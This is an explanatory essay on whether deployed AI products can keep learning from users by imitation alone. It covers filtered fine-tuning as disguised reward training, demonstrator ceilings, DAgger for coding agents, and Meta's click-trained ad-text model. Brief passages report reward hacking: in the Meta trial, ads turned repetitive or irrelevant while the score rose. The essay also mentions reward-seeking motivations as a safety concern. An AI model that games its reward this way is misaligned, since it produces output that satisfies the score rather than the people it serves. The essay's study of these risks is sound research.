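# Can AI products learn from deployment by imitation alone? Commercial pressure toward reward-driven updates

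## Learning from deployment by imitation, correction and reward

Continual learning means updating an AI system after its release so that its use changes how it behaves later. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, counts an agent as a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, when real users work with it. An update can change the model's weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that determine its output, or only a stored memory, such as a file of notes that the system loads before each task. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses a slightly different definition, in which the system's behaviour must change in response to new observations without retraining from scratch.

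Most chatbots learn from their users only through stored memory, if at all. Developers normally freeze the weights at release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot mid-conversation does not change its weights, and that a product that seems to remember its user is drawing on a separate database. Some narrower products do update their weights from use. For example, the coding-assistant company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security.

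A company that trains a model on what its users do can train it to imitate people, including those who correct it, or to produce outputs that users rate highly or that lead to good results. Some AI safety researchers prefer imitation. Whether a company that used only imitation could keep up with its competitors depends on what each method can achieve. In practice, the two methods are harder to tell apart than their names suggest.

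### What a deployment log holds

Suppose a company's support staff use a language model to draft replies to customers. For each customer message, a member of staff sends the model's draft unchanged, edits it before sending, or discards it and writes a new reply. The deployment log records the customer's message, the draft, the reply that was sent, and whatever the company notes afterwards, such as a rating or a second complaint about the same problem.

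A reply that a staff member writes from scratch is a demonstration. An edited draft is a correction, and the person who edited it is the corrector. A user signal is a reaction that contains no replacement text but that a developer can turn into a number, such as a staff member sending a draft unchanged, a customer giving four stars, or a customer returning two days later.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to this at Airbnb, in a pilot with 40 support agents and more than 5,000 customer cases. For each case, the agent saw two draft replies, marked which was better and by how much, recorded whether they had adopted one and why, rated the supporting documents, and flagged missing knowledge. Each agent did this for about 11 cases a day on top of normal work. Updating the models had taken three months with separately collected annotations, but took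 weeks with feedback logged during live work. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's reply 60% of the time and the old system's 33%.

Developers can use the same log for different kinds of training. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) works with records of a context, a model's response and the user's edited version. Suppose the draft promises a refund "soon" and a staff member changes this to "within five working days". A developer can train the model to copy the edited sentence, treat the pair as a preference for the edit over the draft, or count the changed words and use the count as a penalty to reduce. These uses have different weaknesses. A hurried employee may fix only half of a bad draft. Copying the result then teaches the model a half-fixed reply, whereas treating the pair as a preference requires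 only that the edit was an improvement.

Misra and colleagues call a draft that the user leaves unchanged an "empty edit", and in their notation the user's version equals the model's. When the company trains on that record, it treats text the model wrote as a person's work.

### Copying a person and raising a score

The usual way to imitate is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means further training that raises the probability of given target outputs. Write $x$ for the customer's message and its context, $y^\star$ for the reply that a person wrote, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a reply $y$. The imitation objective is

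$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^\star)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^\star\mid x)\big].$$

The objective is to make the human replies across the whole collection $\mathcal{D}$ of messages and replies as probable as possible. The logarithm turns the probability of a full reply into a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, so training raises the probability of each next token that the person wrote. The formula does not include what the customer thought of the reply.

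Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write and then scores what it wrote. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of reply $y$ and $J(\theta)$ the score that the model earns on average. Training moves the weights along the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the weights so that reply $y$ becomes more probable. The formula multiplies that direction by the score and averages over the model's own replies, so high-scoring replies affect the weights strongly and replies with a score of zero have no effect. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets the SFT and RL objectives side by side in much this form, and the formulas differ in only two ways. RL uses text from the model instead of from a person, and it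 multiplies by the score $r$.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training language models, says that imitation can teach a model anything a person can demonstrate, but nothing a person can only judge. A support agent may recognise the ideal answer to a furious customer without being able to write it. And perhaps nobody in the company knows which wording leads to the fewest repeat complaints, although the company can count those complaints in its logs.

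### Filtering the accepted drafts

Now suppose the company takes what looks like the cautious course. It sets up no reward and no RL software. It goes through the log, keeps the drafts that staff sent unchanged, throws the others away, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on what is left. The code is the code for imitation. The text, however, comes from the model, and a staff member's verdict has decided which of it survives. The first training step on this data moves the weights in the direction

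$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ accepted}\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for an accepted draft and 0 for any other. (Averaging over only the kept drafts changes the length of the step but not its direction.) This is the policy gradient with $r$ equal to 1 or 0. Deleting a draft from the data and multiplying its contribution by zero are the same operation.

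Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, drew this connection for a method of teaching a model to reason. The model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers. They fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, then repeated the process. They said the method only approximates a policy gradient, because it takes several training steps on the same batch and uses the model's most probable answer instead of the random samples the formula calls for. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the related point that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are sparse.

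The filter's effect compounds over repeated rounds of training. If the assistant writes half its drafts in a plain style and half in a formal one, and staff accept 80% of the plain drafts and 40% of the formal ones, then 100 drafts yield a training set of 40 plain replies and 20 formal ones. A model that reproduces this set faithfully will write plainly 67% of the time. That share rises to 80% after a second round of drafting and filtering, and to 89% after a third. The odds of a plain draft double each round because staff accept plain drafts at twice the rate of formal ones. The overall acceptance rate rises from 60% to 67%, 72% and then 76%, although nobody has written a reply for the model to copy.

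*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proved the general version. The paper was motivated by image generators that offer several pictures for one prompt, where the user picks a favourite and the favourites end up in later training sets. Each round multiplies an output's share by a weight that grows with how much users like it. If the loop runs only on these selected outputs, the expected reward climbs to the highest level the starting model could reach, and variation in reward disappears. The paper also relates the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a chatbot on a score fitted to people's preferences. When users choose among very many candidates, $t$ rounds of filtering give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength $1/t$ for straying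 from the starting model, so each extra round allows the model to move further from where it began.

Training on the outputs users select can converge on a reply they would not have chosen at the outset. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes drift toward whatever the model shows them. If the model trains on selected outputs alone, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely, and users' preferences settle on it. Adding enough reference data that does not depend on this feedback loop makes the system converge to a single stable mixture, whatever its starting point.

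### Who wrote the text, and who selected it

Replies that staff write themselves behave like such reference data. If staff write plainly half the time, a model trained on all of their replies will write plainly half the time, and another round of training will not change that. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as training in which every example has a reward of +1 and the data do not depend on the model. The same is true of corrections that people write and nobody selects by outcome, although an edited draft usually keeps some of the model's wording.

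Two mixed cases are common enough to matter. A company may train on every reply it sent, both the model's drafts that passed and the staff-written replies that replaced failed drafts. Or it may train only on staff-written replies that satisfied the customer. The table applies the same numbers to each policy. It assumes that staff are equally likely to write in either style, whatever the draft looked like, and that their plain and formal replies satisfy customers at the same rates of 80% and 40%.

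| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted model drafts only | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% | 100% |
| Every reply that went out | 50% | 60% | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Staff-written replies that satisfied the customer | 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| All staff-written replies | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

*Share of drafts in the plain style under each policy.*

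Training on every outgoing reply lets the score influence the model through drafts that staff send unedited, though staff rewriting holds the drift at 75%. Selecting staff-written replies by outcome shifts the model only once, because each round starts again from fresh human text, but it is still a form of reward training. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classifies keeping only high-reward demonstrations, or weighting them by reward, as "reinforcement learning via supervised learning". A support team that kept only replies after which the customer went quiet would be training its model to make customers go quiet, and some of those customers will have given up.

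The loss function, the quantity that the training software minimises, does not show which method a company is using. *GFT* (2026) shows that plain imitation of an expert is formally a policy gradient. The reward is 1 when the model's output matches the expert's exactly and 0 otherwise, with a correction for how rarely the model would have produced that output by itself. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) examines GRPO, a widely used RL method that samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the group. If a checker marks answers right or wrong and the method spreads the credit evenly over all tokens, GRPO reduces to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples, provided the wrong answers stay in with a negative weight. The two performed about equally well on grade-school mathematics and a number puzzle.

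The equivalence concerns the direction of training, and the strength can still differ. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct samples, using the same prompts and checker. The untrained model solved 67.3% of the test problems. One pass of filtering on samples from that model left it at 66.9%, while GRPO reached 77.8%. Three rounds of filtering, with new samples drawn from the latest model after each round, reached 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. GRPO had drawn new samples 300 times, and it also learned from its failures, which a filter discards. The test covered one synthetic counting task and one small model, so the exact figures will not carry over to a support assistant. Still, filtering a company's log once a year is plainly much weaker training than filtering it every night.

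The methods therefore differ in how their data are produced. Imitation-only continual learning updates a deployed model on human demonstrations and corrections, without using a score for results to select or weight them. A reward-driven online update changes the model's weights to raise a score computed from user reactions or task outcomes, even if it is implemented as ordinary SFT.

By this test Airbnb's pilot falls on the reward side, although people took part in every step. Zhao and colleagues trained their reply model on the agents' preferences between two model drafts. In one comparison, training on clear preferences alone raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When they also required that the agent had adopted the draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and citation accuracy was 0.137. Changing the filter changed what the model became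 good at, as one would expect of a reward. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) is harder to classify. Its system logs staff edits to machine-written summaries, and reviewers keep only the edits that clearly improved the text. The reviewers are still selecting, although a person wrote each improvement and they judge the wording without considering how the customer's case turned out.

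### Safety and the cost of abstaining

Safety researchers care which method a company uses because training on a score reinforces outputs for their consequences. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that several of the motivations they fear, such as pursuing reward for its own sake, would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. Imitation compares each output with a fixed example written by a person, so it doesn't directly reward the model for influencing what happens next.

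That preference is of little use if no company can act on it and stay competitive. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use a training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger assesses each proposal on both, as well as on safety, because a plan to do nothing would be perfectly safe but would change nothing. One of the eleven proposals is imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help.

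The support assistant's performance competitiveness depends on whether drafts learned from staff are as good as those of a rival that trains on repeat complaints. Its training competitiveness depends largely on what the human text costs. That text is cheap here, since, as Misra and colleagues point out, people edit drafts because they need the result, so nobody has to pay annotators. If the assistant instead answers customers directly, the log fills with ratings and repeat complaints but no longer includes better replies written by staff.

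## How far imitation can rise above the people it copies

If the support staff misstate the refund policy in one reply out of ten, a model that imitates them perfectly will also misstate it in one reply out of ten. This follows from the training objective. Write $p_H(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a member of staff, picked at random, answers message $x$ with reply $y$. The model's average loss on that message splits into two parts:

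$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_H}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(p_H)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_H\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The entropy $H(p_H)$ measures how much the staff's replies vary, and training the model does not change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the staff's. It is zero when the model matches the staff exactly, including their mistakes. Any change from there raises the loss, even one that gets the refund policy right. Pure imitation therefore does not directly train the model to exceed the level of the people it imitates, called the demonstrator ceiling.

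Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this for a group of demonstrators. Suppose $k$ people supply the data, and let $R(f_i)$ be the average quality of person $i$'s answers. The ideal imitator gives each answer with the average of the probabilities with which the $k$ people give it, so its quality is the average of theirs:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\ \le\ \max_i R(f_i).$$

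A model trained to imitate a group of people cannot beat the best person in the group, and it falls short of that person whenever the members are not all equally good. The proof assumes that the model draws its answers at random from the probabilities it has learned, and that each of the $k$ people is equally likely to have answered any given message. Neither assumption has to hold in a real product.

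### Averaging out mistakes

Developers can control how random a model's choices are with a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the model picks each option with probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}$. Suppose staff give the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time. A model that copies them has 9 to 1 odds of being right at temperature 1 and 81 to 1 odds at temperature 0.5, which makes it right 98.8% of the time. At temperatures near zero, it almost always picks the more common answer. This is still imitation because the company hasn't scored any results.

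Zhang and colleagues showed that sampling at low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. Voting helps when people's errors are independent. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time, because all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time. Voting doesn't remove errors that most people share, and it can make them more frequent. If an outdated manual has led 60% of the staff to the same wrong refund policy, a model trained on their answers is right 40% of the time when it samples at temperature 1 and never right when it always picks the most common answer.

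To measure the effect in chess, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million weights to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, leaving out games by players rated above a chosen limit. With the limit at 1000 or 1300, the model played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. With the limit at 1500, it played no better than the best players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 resemble 1500-rated players who occasionally blunder, each in different ways, but that players rated 1500 don't resemble blundering 2000-rated players. Consistent with this explanation, moves in common positions were less varied in the higher-rated data.

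Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. A support assistant would presumably also gain unevenly, mostly on questions that only a few people get wrong. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

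### Pooling specialists

A single model can also combine the knowledge of people who know different things. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it. When each expert was right about a random 20% of the facts and the errors were scattered, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

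They then gave the experts specialities, so that each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. The model still came close to perfect accuracy, provided that there were enough experts and that they wrote mostly about what they knew. For two experts $a$ and $b$, beating both requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0,$$

where $r$ is the quality of an expert's answer to question $x$ and $g$ is the probability that this expert is the one who answered it. In other words, the better-informed person must tend to be the one who replies. Here a majority of laypeople with a common misconception does less harm, because they write little on the subject. Many support teams meet the condition without trying, since billing questions go to the billing team and the billing replies in the log come from people who understand billing.

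Questions that no single expert could answer were much harder. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in and another which currency that country uses, but naming the currency of the person's birthplace requires both facts. A model trained on both kinds of fact got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple associations. Rewording the training text in varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out skill discovery, in which a model would acquire an ability that none of its sources has.

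A company may not need its assistant to outperform its best employee. It may only want drafts as good as an average agent's, ready within seconds at any hour and at a fraction of the cost. In that case, a rival vendor with a better, reward-trained assistant wins the contract only if customers notice the difference and care about it.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Real imitators often end up well below the ceiling. In a long task, each action changes the situation in which the model chooses the next one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a known result that if a model errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert gets into, its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

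Mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps because an early slip can take the model into situations the expert never faced, where it has no examples to follow. If a model has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, it takes about 5 wrong steps on average over 100 steps and about 19 over 200. A model that recovered immediately would average 0.1 and 0.2.

Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, collects the expert's answers in the situations that the model itself reaches. The first model trains on the expert's own runs. It then performs the task while the expert states what they would have done in each situation. A new model trains on these answers and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The bound on how much worse the model does than the expert falls from $T^2\epsilon$ to roughly $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the models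 reached, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the length of the task, $T$. But $u$ may be as large as $T$ if one mistake can ruin everything, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which a person steered a kart around a track floating in space. More laps by the person did not help plain imitation, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, plain imitators kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its runs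 contained no example of getting free.

A product with human correctors collects data similar to DAgger's during ordinary use. When an assistant promises a customer something it should not have and a staff member takes over the conversation, the log records an example of recovering from the assistant's own mistake. The same happens when an operator takes the controls of a household robot. The similarity is only partial, because DAgger collects the expert's answer for every situation, while a corrector steps in only after noticing that something is wrong.

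### Corrections against rewards in coding agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to coding agents, which fix a bug by searching files, editing code and running tests over many turns. A larger language model replaced the human expert as the teacher. Either the teacher or the student, chosen at random, took each turn, and the teacher's share of turns shrank as training went on. The student trained on what the teacher would have done at every turn, including the turns the student took itself.

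They compared this with other training methods on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a fix works. One of those methods, on-policy distillation, lets the student work alone, then trains it to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own output (on-policy data).

| Training method | Student with 4 billion weights | Student with 8 billion weights |
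|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

*Share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, as measured by Li and colleagues.*

The weak result for RL is only limited evidence against the method. Li and colleagues ran it on just 293 tasks, chosen for moderate difficulty, while the other methods could draw on 2,338. The students also solved few tasks to begin with, which left RL little success to reinforce. Imitation could directly teach them basic habits such as submitting a fix, which the smaller student did in 52% of its attempts before training, 53% after RL and 98% after SFT.

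RL, with no teacher, did much better in Chaudhry's counting task, where the untrained model could already solve most of the problems. Two comparisons on small models are weak evidence, but they fit the view that imitation is the quicker way to reach a good teacher's level, and that a score matters more once no better teacher is available.

The SFT in this comparison used tests to select which of the teacher's attempts to train on, so it was not pure imitation. The DAgger students trained on all of the teacher's answers with equal weight and still did better. Showing the student what to do where it goes wrong helped more here than filtering by outcome, which is encouraging for a company that wants to avoid scoring results.

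As Ross and colleagues had seen with the kart, adding more data of the wrong kind stopped helping. On a subset of 100 tasks, the small SFT student peaked at 20% and slipped to 19% with further training data, while the DAgger student rose to 26%. Li and colleagues measured the KL divergence between student and teacher in situations the student had reached by itself. For SFT it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, while for DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The method would cost a company more than it costs a laboratory, because having a person state the right action at every turn is more expensive than having a model do it.

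In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a setup closer to human correction. The student begins the task alone, and a stronger "expert" model takes over at a random turn and finishes it. In one attempt, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. Training on the expert's part of such attempts gave a relative improvement over plain imitation of 14% for a student with 7 billion weights and 13% for one with 32 billion. Here, too, the training data included only attempts that passed the tests, so the gain did not come from imitation alone.

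Lauffer and colleagues also found that training a student on its own successful attempts could make it considerably worse. Some attempts passed the tests despite long stretches of rereading the same files, and the student picked up the habit. A support company that trains on accepted drafts runs a similar risk, since a draft can be good enough to send and still contain flaws that the model could learn to repeat.

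### When the closest match is failure

DAgger works only if the model can do what the expert would do. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a case where it can't. A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other trials, the pile collapses. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also let the pile collapse in almost exactly the way the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

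The SFT objective gives this result as well. It averages the log-probability of what the person did,

$$0.95\,\log\pi(\text{fast success})+0.05\,\log\pi(\text{collapse}).$$

The robot's motors keep the first term very low regardless of training, but the second term can still rise as collapse becomes more likely. A slow success doesn't appear in the formula because the person never produced one, so any probability given to slow success is taken from collapse, which lowers the second term.

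Text models can run into the same trouble. Suppose a staff member tells a customer that they have just called the warehouse and that the parcel will leave tonight. An assistant trained to imitate that reply becomes more likely to write the same sentence, even if it cannot make phone calls. It should instead say that somebody will check with the warehouse, but the log may contain no such reply because the staff never needed to write one.

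Christiano's larger concern is safety. A copying system is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out most catastrophes, such as a scheme to take over the world. An imperfect copy doesn't guarantee this, because what it does depends on how it approximates behaviour it cannot reproduce exactly. In the block example, the guarantee would not even be welcome, because the desired result is something the person never does.

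Having the person demonstrate by steering the robot's own arm solves part of the problem, because the robot can then physically do everything it is shown. The two still differ in what they can perceive or work out. Christiano considers it sensible to respond by returning to maximisation, for instance by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. This reintroduces a score, but one based on the action rather than its outcome. He also thinks direct imitation is worth trying to repair, and suggests making the demonstrator more capable with an AI helper, which is the idea behind imitative amplification.

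### Copying a learner

People get better at what they do by learning. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2026 that a model trained to imitate records of people learning would not acquire the ability to learn, however many records it was trained on.

Byrnes gives the example of a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by RL, starting from random play. A developer trains an imitator on a record of the program's first million moves, during which the program steadily improves, and then freezes the imitator's weights. The imitator may well play as skilfully as the program did in the record. Byrnes expects that the program would keep improving over the next ten million moves but the imitator would not.

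The program improves because an update rule keeps changing its weights. To keep up, the frozen imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes in its activations, the temporary values a network computes while processing an input. An imitator with unlimited computing power could find the learning rule by searching all possible programs, but a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can represent only a small part of that range. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the results of a long learning process is to run it, and a developer who does that is no longer doing imitation. On his view, a language model can imitate someone who has spent a month on introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics, but it cannot imitate the learning itself in a way that would extend to years of work on a field absent from its training data.

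Commenters replied that a language model can write notes, reread them and build on its earlier conclusions, so a long context (the text that the model can take into account at once) might achieve much of what changing the weights would. Byrnes answered that notes are only more text. He imagines a model that has a linear algebra textbook in its context but no linear algebra in its training data. To write each new token, the model would have to make sense of the textbook in a single pass through its layers. It would have to grasp eigenvectors in that pass without already understanding matrices, and its own notes would be as hard to understand as the book.

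The commenters held their position, arguing that a model might learn to write explanations that suit its own way of reading, and that much valuable research does not require a conceptual step as large as linear algebra. One of them trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 tries of a standard rule for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, and reported that the network kept learning up to the 100th try. Byrnes accepts that a frozen network can imitate a few steps of learning, so the experiment does not settle the dispute, which is over millions of steps. Another commenter was inclined to agree with Byrnes that fixed weights are not enough, but leaned towards thinking that occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning would be.

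*What are the real problems of continual learning?* leaves the question open. It suggests that taking notes, retrieving stored documents and training the contents of a context back into the weights may together be enough, with cost and technical difficulty as the main obstacles. It is also possible that the sharp boundary between context and weights has to be removed. The essay adds that a language model may reach new insights in a field even if a mathematician new to that field would learn it more efficiently.

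In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Byrnes extends his argument to frozen models trained by RL, so these results bear on it. They make it hard to argue that a model must learn as people do before it can contribute anything new, though proving a famous conjecture does not require building a new field from nothing. The results are much weaker evidence that imitation alone can produce new contributions, because the systems behind them did not learn by imitation alone. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes how developers train large language models in several stages that often include RL on various kinds of reward. Proofs also suit reward training unusually well, because a program can check whether a proof is valid.

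The weights of a deployed product do not have to stay frozen. The support company can retrain its assistant every week on what its staff have written, so that it picks up whatever they have worked out since the last update. But people still have to work out the solutions first. When a new router starts to fail, someone on the staff has to find the cause and write down the fix before the assistant can pass it on to other customers.

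## Advertising text on Facebook: an imitation model tested against a reward-trained one

In early 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook, tested two versions of a writing assistant for advertisers, one trained only by imitation and one trained further with rewards based on records of what Facebook users click. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* that advertisers who had the reward-trained version got a 6.7% higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times an ad is shown). All five authors worked at Meta when they did the research.

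The assistant, Text Generation, rewrites what an advertiser has already written. A bookshop might enter a line inviting people to spend the weekend with a new book, and a language model offers several variations. The shop can accept, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions at once. Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best.

Meta launched the product in November 2023 with a 7-billion-weight version of its open model Llama 2 Chat, fine-tuned to imitate rewrites of existing ads. The 70-billion-weight version had produced those rewrites, following instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". The trial's control model also learned from rewrites by contractors who followed similar instructions. The large model's rewrites were more creative but contained more invented facts, while the contractors' were often better but less varied. Nobody picked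 the examples by how many clicks they drew, so the control had no information about how Facebook users respond and could at best match the skill of the contractors and the larger model.

### How AdLlama learned from clicks

Jiang and colleagues call their reward-trained model AdLlama and the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. Even before Text Generation existed, many advertisers ran several handwritten texts for one ad, keeping the image, title and target audience the same. This makes the texts' click rates comparable, whereas a restaurant's ad and an estate agent's ad draw very different click rates whatever their wording. The method starts with about 7 million pairs of these old ads that differed only in the main text. The researchers kept only texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times.

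They then trained a reward model, a network that gives a text $y$ written for a prompt $x$ a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The scores have to predict which text in a pair drew the higher click rate, according to

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two texts with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a text that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of winning. On pairs held back from training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Some of its errors come from chance in the click records. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and Facebook shows each 2,000 times, the worse text will get more clicks about a third of the time, and no judge could predict when. A weak score can still be useful when training averages it over very many texts.

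In the last step, AdLlama started as a copy of the control model and wrote rewrites for the reward model to score. An RL algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the model, then adjusted its weights $\phi$ toward

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\Big].$$

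The prompts $x$ come from $\mathcal{D}$, a collection of about 5.5 million human-written ad texts, and $y$ is the model's own rewrite. The first term is the rewrite's predicted appeal to people who click on ads. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without this penalty, the model could move toward strange texts that score well only because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The third term is a penalty of $\alpha$ per token, which Jiang and colleagues added because the model tended to write too much.

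The penalties did not fully prevent reward hacking. After a certain number of training steps, the score kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose among saved versions of the model using a second reward model, trained on separate data, and a small round of human ratings.

### The trial and what 6.7% is worth

The trial ran for 10 weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, and covered 34,849 US advertisers and about 640,000 ad variations. Meta randomly assigned 17,217 advertisers to AdLlama and the other 17,632 to the control. Jiang and colleagues compared click-through rates on ads meant to prompt an immediate action, such as a purchase or a sign-up. They counted every such ad an advertiser created during the trial, so the average includes advertisers who ignored the suggestions.

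After adjustment for each advertiser's earlier click rate, budget, industry and other traits, the click rate was 6.7% higher in relative terms with AdLlama than with the control (p = 0.0296). The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. The unadjusted rates were further apart, at 3.04% for the control and 3.44% for AdLlama.

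Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, although they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. But more variations also give the delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the number of variations rather than their quality.

The click rate rose from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Suppose the bookshop pays $10 for every thousand times Facebook shows its ad, and spends $1,000. At the baseline rate of 3.1%, it gets 3,100 clicks at 32.3 cents each. With 6.7% more clicks, it gets about 3,308 at 30.2 cents each. If one click in fifty leads to a sale, the shop sells to 66 people instead of 62.

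Four more sales per $1,000 is a modest gain for one shop but a large one for the platform. Meta's *2026* (2026) reports that improvements to ad ranking raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% in the last quarter of 2025, after the company doubled the computing hardware for training its main ranking model and changed the model's design. That figure covers all of Facebook, whereas the 6.7% gain applies to the advertisers in the trial, who were competing with one another for the same users' attention. The gain might shrink if every advertiser had the better model. Still, Meta already owned the click records, and further training of a 7-billion-weight model is cheap by its standards. A company in that position has little apparent reason to leave the gain to a rival.

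### What the trial leaves open

The comparison changed two things at once, because AdLlama was trained with RL and also on information from millions of click comparisons that the control never received. Jiang and colleagues call the control "naive". They showed that a company can use click data to beat a model trained without it, but not that using the data required RL.

AdLlama also did not learn during deployment. Its reward came from old ads written by people, and Jiang and colleagues describe the training as a single round of offline RL. They suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training so that the model could follow new trends and try styles absent from the old data. The trial doesn't show how much this loop would help, or how much it would worsen the reward hacking they had already seen in one round.

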